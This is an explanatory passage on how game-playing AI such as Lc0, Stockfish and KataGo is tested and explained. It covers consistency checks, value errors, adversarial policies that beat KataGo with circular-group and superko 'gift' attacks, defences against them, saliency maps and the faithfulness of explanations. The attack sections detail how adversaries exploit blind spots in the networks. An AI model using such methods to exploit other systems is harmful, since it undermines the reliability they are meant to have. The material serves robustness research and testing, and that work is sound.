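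Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those with the largest mismatches, and makes new ones by exchanging and moving pieces. With 1,600 evaluations per search, between 0.08% and 0.2% of the positions the algorithm tried in three runs had mismatches above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions. Testers can use the algorithm to find failures, but its failure rate does not measure how often they occur in ordinary play.

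### The same checks on Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues ran all four checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its neural network and once with its hand-written evaluation. They adjusted the amount of search so that both versions were about as strong as Lc0 with 400 evaluations. This took 81,000 positions per search with the network and 4.1 million with the hand-written evaluation.

Both versions of Stockfish failed each check in some positions. Mismatches above 0.5 occurred in 0.8–1.8% of positions with the network and in 0.2–0.4% with the hand-written evaluation. These rates are higher than Lc0's, but the two programs' scores are not comparable because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, while Lc0 does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's scores are therefore more extreme, which makes the mismatches larger.

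Stockfish's hand-written evaluation looks more consistent than its network, but it also had about fifty times as much search. When the researchers limited its search to the same 81,000 positions, it did about as badly as the network or worse, and on rotated boards its rate of mismatches above 0.5 rose to 6.9%. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. People can read every rule in a hand-written evaluation, but that alone does not make the program's scores consistent.

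### When policy and value disagree

A learned player's policy and value outputs can also disagree about a single position. The policy may favour a winning move while the value output predicts defeat. AlphaZero's loss function has a separate term for each output but doesn't penalise disagreement between them.

Grupen and colleagues measured this disagreement by deriving a second policy from the value output. They applied the network to the position after each legal move and gave the move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of that position for the player making the move. They then compared this policy with AlphaZero's own using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

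The measure exaggerates the disagreement, because values between −1 and 1 produce fairly even probabilities. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and the policy and value outputs are both exactly right. The policy gives the winning move 100%, but the policy derived from the values gives it only 55%. The divergence is 0.59 even though the outputs agree. The divergence averaged 0.975 in the Connect Four positions that Grupen and colleagues examined.

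The value errors are clearer evidence. In noughts and crosses, AlphaZero learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but in about 4% of all positions the squared error of its value output was above 3, out of a maximum of 4. In those positions it predicted, with high confidence, a loss when the position was won or a win when it was lost. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

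To find such errors in larger games, the researchers had AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always chose the move it rated worst. This led to 52,768 different late-game Connect Four positions with a squared error above 1.

In the noughts-and-crosses games, search compensated for these errors, and AlphaZero still played the right moves. In Haque's pawn endgame, the policy preferred the winning move, but the value error led the search away from it. A tester who looks only at the final moves may therefore miss an error in the network until it appears in a position where the search cannot correct it.

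Grupen and colleagues reduced both problems by changing the training. Their program sometimes chooses moves by value instead of search, and also trains on rotated or reflected copies of the positions where its values are most inconsistent. This cut the average squared error from 2.36 to 1.29 on the Connect Four positions they had collected.

### What a consistent program can still get wrong

Fluri and colleagues warn that a program can pass their checks and still have errors. A program that scored every position at 0 would pass all four without knowing anything about chess. If its policy also gave every move the same probability, the measure used by Grupen and colleagues would show perfect agreement.

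A strong program could be consistently wrong. If its network misjudges a certain kind of position, it may misjudge the mirror image by the same amount, and comparing the two scores would then miss the error. Training on mirrored positions makes the scores more likely to match, but both can still be wrong. Training a program to pass a check therefore makes that check less useful as a test.

Improving one kind of consistency may not improve another. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older language model, on forecasting questions. They prompted it to make its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Large violations of this rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

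## Why can superhuman Go programs be beaten by simple tricks?

Matches, endgame tables and consistency checks can only sample a program's play, so they easily miss a rare flaw. A more direct way to look for flaws is to train a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat the first. In Go, such adversaries have beaten programs far stronger than any human, even though amateurs can beat the adversaries.

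### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could win against a fixed player, beyond the value of the game. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the players swap sides after each game. Two perfect players would then average 0.5 each, so

exploitability = 0.5 − the player's average score against its best opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock scores 0 against an opponent who always chooses paper, so the rock player's exploitability is 0.5, the maximum. A player who chooses at random averages 0.5 against anyone, so that player's exploitability is 0. When these two players meet, each averages 0.5, and the result doesn't show that the one who always chooses rock is easy to beat.

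Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020) found the same effect in Leduc poker, a very small version of the game. Against a weak learned player, a nearly optimal program won only about 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won, while an opponent trained specifically against that player won 93%.

Calculating the best opponent against a given program exactly would require searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go. Training an adversary is feasible because the program under attack no longer learns. Its replies are therefore part of the adversary's environment, like the rules, which leaves a one-player problem that ordinary training methods can handle.

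The best opponent does at least as well as any adversary that training finds, so the adversary's results give a lower bound on the player's exploitability. If the adversary wins 97% of its games, the player scores 0.03 and its exploitability is at least 0.47. If training finds no winning adversary, the player may still be exploitable, because a better method might have found one.

Timbers and colleagues point out that in games like chess and Go, a strong program that loses only to one very clever line is, by this measure, as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training the adversary needs.

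### Earlier attacks on learned players

Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against their own copies of AlphaZero. In chess, the adversary beat an early version of the program but none of the later ones. They think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game it could learn from. The chess program was also fairly weak, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best chess programs.

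In Go, the adversary won by exploiting the way computers score a finished game. The game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree to remove stones that are certain to be captured, but the usual rules for computer Go count every stone still on the board. The AlphaZero copy passed while such enemy stones remained in its territory, so it lost games that a human referee would have awarded to it. In a later version of the study, the adversary won 90% of games when the player did not search and 65% when the player used 800 visits per move.

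Just before the losing pass, the network's value output predicted a certain win. In one game, the search corrected this estimate to 0.23, but it had already visited the pass so many times that the program passed anyway.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the position instead of training an opponent. They took positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They judged that a stone made no difference if a stronger search gave nearly the same chance of winning after it as after a pass.

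Adding two stones could make the networks choose a clearly worse move in over 90% of games. KataGo with 50 simulations per move made such a mistake in 58% of games. Amateur players who examined the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously worse.

A real opponent cannot put stones on the board for both sides. The altered positions also have a false history, in which the program seems to have just played a pointless move. An adversary that has to play a whole game by the rules is a more realistic test.

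### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such adversaries against KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but did not use its parameters. The adversary started with a random network and played against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. It searched with a form of MCTS that used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies.

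The first adversary rediscovered the passing trick. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won these games under normal human scoring. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

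They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the new adversary found a way to capture large groups of stones. It also worked against KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The test at 10 million visits had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even the lower figure is more than half.

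Training the attack took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on a single graphics processor), which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 10%, because its estimate for KataGo is higher. By either estimate, the attack took substantial computation, but far less than training a stronger Go program in the usual way.

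By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the adversaries are "still pretty weak" and that his team had beaten them fairly easily. A single rating scale cannot describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

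The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

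### How the trick works

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

In the attack, the adversary starts a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which has few liberties. A human amateur would see this at once, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the ring, often dozens of stones, and wins.

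For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Search does not help much because it scores future positions with the same network, which rates most of them as wins as long as the ring is still on the board.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a discussion of the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network had to pass information from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suggests that at each stone, the network takes a running total from one side, adds that stone's liberties, and passes the new total on.

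Counting liberties along a group works for a line of stones or a branching group, where the count stops at the ends. A ring has no ends, so the count can go around more than once. If a ring has five liberties, the total is 5 after one lap but 10 after two, which makes the ring look much safer than it is. A programmer would prevent this by marking the stones already counted, but that takes extra memory, and a network would have to learn to do it.

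Wu edited the losing positions to break the ring, leaving the rest of the fight much as it was, and the misjudgement disappeared. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another copy of AlphaZero, badly misjudge rings. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but they do not show that double counting is the mechanism. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, though not in every detail.

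### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play provides little training signal for learning a better way to count liberties. Wu estimates that large rings at risk of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network's faulty method works in almost all games.

Both sides in self-play also have the same blind spot. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, and the game seldom produces the result that would correct the network.

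Even a few examples would not be enough, because rings vary in size, in the number of liberties, and in whether the group inside can survive. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces millions of them. Wu thinks the network transfers too little of what it learns from ordinary fights to rings, and so makes mistakes even in ring positions that people find simple.

Some idealised forms of self-play converge to unexploitable play. One is fictitious play, in which each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. AlphaZero's training has no such guarantee, because it uses recent games between copies of one player and never looks for the best reply to that player.

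### Three attempts at a defence

Training a program on the positions it gets wrong can stop a known attack but leave the program vulnerable to variations of it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with a circular attack underway, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it used a slightly different circular attack to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

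In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The table shows how often the adversaries won at different numbers of visits per move by the program under attack. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was built from, with the computation used to train the program.

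| Program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
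| Transformer | Circular | – | – | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's extra training thus failed to remove the weakness. The May 2024 version did worse than the December 2023 one, but it faced a different adversary, so this does not show that KataGo became weaker against circular attacks in general.

The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play.

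KataGo learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, without forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. But each new adversary found another kind of ring. The ninth usually made one with a very small group inside, though the size of that group makes little difference to a human defender.

The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a circular attack, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

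The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66% of games against the new one when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. If the stone-by-stone counting in Wu's explanation were the whole problem, this change should have helped. Their program played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

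Most of the computation counted in the table's 467% figure for this attack had already gone into the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

Convolutions may still make rings harder to learn, but they are not the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they cannot rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. They also did not test whether a much larger transformer would avoid the problem.

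### The "gift" error

The gift attack in the table depends on the superko rule rather than on rings. This rule forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the position so that this would break the rule, so one of the adversary's groups that had seemed lost survives.

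The same shape is common in ordinary games, where the superko rule almost never matters and the gift does no harm. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions stay the same when he changes the version of the rule, even though the network receives the rules as an input. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless, even in the rare cases where it isn't.

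This blind spot is only two or three moves deep. A longer search soon reaches the illegal recapture, which the rules code detects without the network, so the attack is much less effective at high visit counts. But in a circular attack, the search may have to follow the play until the ring is almost captured before the network's estimate changes.

### How serious are these weaknesses?

How often the flaw appears depends on whether the opponent is looking for it. A player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games will rarely see it. KataGo had been in public use for years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and they know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited the weakness. The positions are arguably contrived, but the adversary reaches them from an empty board by legal moves, and a person can do the same.

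One commenter on the 2023 post made a different objection, that someone who could play millions of training games against an exact simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would probably find a way to beat him too. This is a good reason not to treat exploitability as a sign of general weakness. However, Carlsen could change his play after a few strange defeats, while a program that is no longer being trained repeats its mistake.

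Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that does not depend on how much computation an attack takes. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled player, without hindsight, could take over and reliably do much better. All the versions of KataGo they tested fail this standard, because an amateur who took over would capture the stones inside the ring.

More search makes attacks harder, as the falling win rates show, but this defence takes a lot of computation. KataGo still lost most of its games when its search increased from 4,096 to 10 million visits.

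KataGo's developers can also patch any known attack with fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. This may eventually favour the defender, and Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. So far, however, a patch against one adversary has not protected KataGo against the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding many different attacks faster, training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack.

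### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site announced new, very strong networks in March and April 2026, and the project has since released transformer networks. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, these give significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights.

Tseng and colleagues' win rates do not apply to these networks, which came later and were trained differently. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable, so the change of design alone does not show that the newer networks are safe. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still have difficulty with.

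In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. In the deciding game he had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a calm game in which Shin avoided fighting and secured territory rather than using a circular attack. The best human player needed a two-stone start to win a match by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

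### Do alpha-beta programs have similar weaknesses?

People have also beaten alpha-beta programs with tricks. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura won a blitz game against Rybka, then the strongest chess program, by locking the pawns and moving his pieces back and forth. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead in material, so it avoided the draw by opening the position, which favoured Nakamura.

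Errors like this are often easier to diagnose than KataGo's. A programmer who suspects that null-move pruning has missed a zugzwang can turn the pruning off and search again. If the score changes, the pruning is the likely cause. Searching a few plies deeper can reveal a horizon effect. KataGo has no separate rule for rings that Wu could turn off, so he had to infer the problem from edited positions.

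This advantage applies mainly to errors in the search. A systematic error in Stockfish's learned evaluation could be as hard to trace as KataGo's.

It is unclear whether an adversary could find and exploit such an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the failed attempt by Timbers and colleagues involved a chess player much weaker than Stockfish.

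## Why is a learned player's move hard to explain?

A complete record of a learned player's calculations does not by itself explain its move. David Wu had all of KataGo's parameters and could repeat any of its calculations, but he still had to edit board positions to work out that rings of stones cause its network to make errors.

### What people want from an explanation

A programmer looking for a bug may want the steps of the calculation. A player who expected a different move wants to know why the program chose this one instead. A student wants a reason that also applies to other positions, such as the rule that a rook belongs behind a passed pawn.

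We can record every step of AlphaZero's calculation, but its network does over a billion multiplications for each position. At one multiplication a second, reading a printout of a one-minute search could take more than 100 million years. The printout would show how each number follows from earlier ones and that the search visited the chosen move most often, but not which numbers mattered or what would have to change for the program to play another move. Similarly, Pálsson (2024) writes in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that we know the exact formulas behind a network's decisions, but their complexity makes the reasons very hard to work out.

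Explaining why a player chose one move over another requires comparing what follows from each. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for features that appear after one move but not the other, such as a passed pawn or a restricted piece. A general reason should also help in positions that nobody considered when stating it.

### Where the difficulty comes from

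In 2017, a programmer could learn how Stockfish judged king safety by reading the code that did it. AlphaZero has no such code. It judges positions with a network of 23 million parameters, which training adjusts together to reduce a single loss, and nothing in that loss rewards keeping each concept in a separate part of the network. For example, two units might output 3 and 1, and later layers might use their sum to measure danger to the king and their difference to measure mobility. Neither unit alone measures either thing, and changing a weight that feeds one of them alters both measures.

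The search adds another problem, because it rates moves by averages. When alpha-beta search rejects a move, there is usually a reply that refutes it, but MCTS may reject a move that has no single refutation. Suppose 100 simulations of a move average 0.255. All of them may have returned about 0.255, which would mean the move is slightly inferior in every line. But the average would be the same if 90 had returned 0.35 and ten had returned −0.6, which would mean the move is usually good but risky. A move may also have few visits because the policy gave it a low prior, like the winning check in Plaskett's puzzle. In that case, the program rejected the move because it hardly searched it.

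Some of what a network has learned has no human name, though people can sometimes supply one afterwards. Chess masters noticed that AlphaZero often pushed its h-pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king, and they called this the "march of the rook's pawn" (cited in Press and Golubev). Other patterns are harder to put into words. Press and Golubev had language models look for features that are more common in winning chess positions than in losing ones. One that Claude Opus 5 found applies when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A computer can check this exactly, but a player would be unlikely to give it as a reason for a move.

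The benefit of a move may also come too late for anyone to follow. The value output learns from the final results of games, so its score for a quiet move can reflect consequences dozens of moves later without representing any particular line of play. Even an exact line may not explain the move. The longest win in Haque's five-piece endgame takes 131 plies. A tablebase proves that the first move wins and can supply every move up to checkmate, but a person who plays through the line may see no purpose in most of its moves. An alpha-beta program's moves would be just as hard to explain if they came from the same tablebase.

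### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally considered this too high because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Some commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game.

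Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and one of its networks predicted which moves people would play. Its team put the chance of a human choosing move 37 at one in 10,000, a figure that Press and Golubev take from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AlphaGo's search used such predictions as priors, so it must have found values high enough to outweigh the move's very low prior. The team could say that the move was unusual and that the search had preferred it, and they could look up how often the search visited it, its average value and the continuation that AlphaGo expected. None of these facts is a reason such as "this stone will help in a later fight". Go players have since suggested such reasons, but even a good reason for the move may not be what led AlphaGo to play it.

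The same readings gave no warning when AlphaGo made a serious mistake on move 79 of the fourth game. Hassabis reported that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a board or screen that most affected a program's output. Many methods make one by changing the input, for example by removing a piece, and measuring how the output changes. This can highlight the wrong parts. Removing a player's queen makes every move worse, so the queen may look important even when it has nothing to do with the chosen move.

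Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to avoid this. It converts the values of the moves into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the move's value. When a piece is removed, Δp is the drop in the chosen move's share. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of the other moves before and after, so it is large if removing the piece changes how those moves compare with each other. The piece's score is

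S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose a program has three moves and prefers A:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Score of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces present | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Without the knight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Without the queen | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Without the pawn | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |

The knight scores highest because only move A depends on it. The queen scores 0 because losing it hurts all three moves equally. Removing the pawn makes B better and leaves A unchanged, so Puri and colleagues would call the pawn irrelevant to A. SARFA lowers the pawn's score, but only from 0.50 to 0.46 in this example.

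Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1,600 and 2,000. The players solved 57% without a map and 72% with SARFA's maps of Stockfish's moves. With maps from two older methods, they solved only 41% and 25%, fewer than with no map. But a map that highlights the pieces involved in the only correct move also gives players a hint. The experiment shows that SARFA's maps direct attention to useful places, but it doesn't show that they explain why Stockfish chose the move.

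People also read more into these maps than they contain. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Programs often open a tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map may light up at the tunnel, which suggests that the program is aiming for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the program had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not. They also collected 46 claims about programs' behaviour from papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three had further experimental support.

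Another check is to replace some of a network's trained parameters with random ones, which should change the map. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) found that most of the tested methods passed this check. But the maps from one method, Noise Sensitivity, hardly depended on the output layer, which has the most influence on the program's decision.

Board games allow a more direct test, because the program can play on after a change. Pálsson trained an AlphaZero-style player for Breakthrough, a simple game in which the first player to get a piece across the board wins. When the program played itself from the positions its network rated best, the side to move won 90% of games. Removing the piece that a map ranked highest cut this to about 50% for the best methods and 66% for the worst, while removing the lowest-ranked piece made almost no difference,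 so the maps had found pieces that mattered. But which methods did best depended on the test. Occlusion, which blanks out one part of the input at a time, was among the best here but came last at picking out the piece that would win the game four plies before the end. The tests covered only the value output, not the choice of move.

### Surrogate models and general reasons

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. For example, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of 13 terms to Stockfish's network, but it missed a substantial part of what the network calculates. A more complex surrogate would match the network more closely but be harder to understand. Even a surrogate that matches closely can base its scores on different features of the position. If every sample position with an open centre also gave one side a pair of bishops, a surrogate could attribute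 the score to the bishops when the network had based it on the centre.

Press and Golubev test whether a reason also holds in new positions. They write each reason as a short program that returns true or false for a position. Stockfish continues play from the best move and from a weaker alternative, and a good reason should be true in the positions after the best move and false in those after the alternative. It should also be false in a third group, where the player began with the best move but later lost the advantage. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in the third, so it did not explain the advantage. A reason's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, measured on positions the model has not seen.

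Language models that wrote reasons directly averaged between 3% and 17%. With BinProp, a method that first collects rules from 200,000 winning and losing positions, they averaged between 17% and 30%. Tossing a coin for each position would score higher, averaging about 35%. Real rules can do worse than a coin toss because the positions are so similar that a rule may be true in all of them or in none, which scores 0.

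Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations in 60% of 232 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 71%, so the preference may be due to chance. Press and Golubev also say that their score does not measure whether a reason matches the engine's internal reasoning.

### Summaries of the search tree

An advantage of explaining a move from the search tree is that the program used the tree to choose the move. In the earlier example with 16 visits, an accurate summary comparing the two moves might read: "Move X received 12 visits and averaged 0.10, while move Y received 4 and averaged 0.05."

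A real search tree is too large and uneven for most users to read. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to answer questions about the tree. Their system sorts each question into a category, checks whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer it, and searches further if it doesn't. It then writes an answer based on visits, values and risk. They report that this works without the hand-written logical rules that earlier systems needed.

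Searching further after the user asks about a move can make the program's answer better informed but less accurate as an account of the decision, because positions examined only after the question cannot have influenced the move. A summary of an AlphaZero-style search also cannot explain why the network gave a position a particular score, such as 0.10.

### Queen

In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton University trained a language model called Queen to put a chess network's judgement into words (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). They connected one of Lc0's networks to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, through added layers that let SmolLM3 use the network's internal numbers as it writes. Queen produces an analysis in prose, followed by a recommended move and the line of play it expects.

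The language model first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which checks are possible. It then learned the format from about 8,400 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the seven training rounds that followed, Queen explained the positions after three promising moves, another language model merged these texts into an explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish's evaluations were used to filter out texts whose main line was worse than Queen's previous one.

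Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over the seven rounds, on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2,071. Each rating is approximate because it comes from only 32 games.

Much of this strength depends on the Lc0 network. Before the seven rounds, the version with the network was rated 1,782, and a version that received a written list of the pieces instead was rated 514. The paper gives the same rating to another program that lost all 32 of its games, so 514 mainly means that a program was too weak to measure. A version that kept the network but skipped the questions about the board was also rated 514, which suggests that the language model has to learn to read the network before it can use it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the finished Queen.

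In 1,000 positions from human games, 97% of Queen's recommended moves avoided a serious mistake, but only 67% of its full lines did, so in about three cases out of ten a sound move was supported by a faulty line. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the written explanations for their use of chess ideas, giving Queen's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. An example printed in the paper describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

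The researchers also tested whether Queen simply copies the Lc0 network's move and adds a justification. They chose 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen's choice differed from the network's in 538 of them, which is good evidence against simple copying. But in those positions Queen's text defends a different move, so it cannot explain why the network preferred its own. The researchers did not test whether the reasons Queen states are the ones that led to its move.

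### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the game. It is faithful if it correctly describes what made the program choose the move. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and people give such explanations too. Pálsson notes that we may decide by intuition and, when asked why, offer reasons we did not consider at the time.

User satisfaction is a poor test even of whether an explanation is useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to people recruited online. After a wrong move in practice, one group saw the right move with an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A second group saw it with an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw only the move. The groups were about equally satisfied.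 But on later puzzles without help, the informative group averaged 0.129 on a scale that rewards speed and few mistakes, compared with 0.102 for the group with empty explanations and 0.110 for the group with none. The difference between the informative group and the group with no explanations was not statistically significant. An explanation can also teach well while misdescribing the program, but the study could not test this because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

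To test whether an explanation is faithful, a tester has to change what it mentions and see whether the program's choice changes. If the stated reason for a move is that it attacks a weak pawn, the tester can protect the pawn while altering as little else as possible. If the program still plays the move, the attack on the pawn was probably not decisive. The tester should also change things that the explanation leaves out, and these changes should not affect the move. Wu's edits to KataGo's losing positions were a test of this kind. One edit is rarely enough, because moving a single piece can change a chess position in several ways.

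Researchers could also train a player with a deliberate flaw, such as overvaluing knights, and see whether the explanations of its bad moves mention knights.

Queen writes its analysis before giving its move, which allows another test. A tester could stop it partway, insert a refutation of the move it was about to recommend, and let it continue. If it still recommended the same move after such changes, the written reasons would have little to do with its choice. If the move changed, the text would have some influence, though factors missing from the text might also affect the choice.

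## What have researchers found inside these networks?

David Wu tested his explanation of KataGo's errors by changing the position on the board. Anyone who has a network's parameters can also examine its calculation directly. Each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and a researcher can record these numbers or change them during the calculation. Most of this work on chess has used AlphaZero or networks from Lc0.

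### Human concepts in AlphaZero

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict a concept, such as king safety, from a layer's activations. Training a probe doesn't change the network. In the earlier example, two units had outputs of 3 and 1. Their sum measured danger to the king, and their difference measured mobility. A probe for danger would learn the weights 1 and 1, which give 4, and a probe for mobility would learn the weights 1 and −1, which give 2.

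McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every depth of the network and at many stages of its training. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on positions not used to train the probes. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board input and on a network with random parameters.

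AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet its activations predicted many of these concepts well. Many probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved rapidly. Accuracy usually rose over the first half of the network and then levelled off. Probes on the raw input or the random network generally did much worse, so training must have made the concepts easier to read from the activations.

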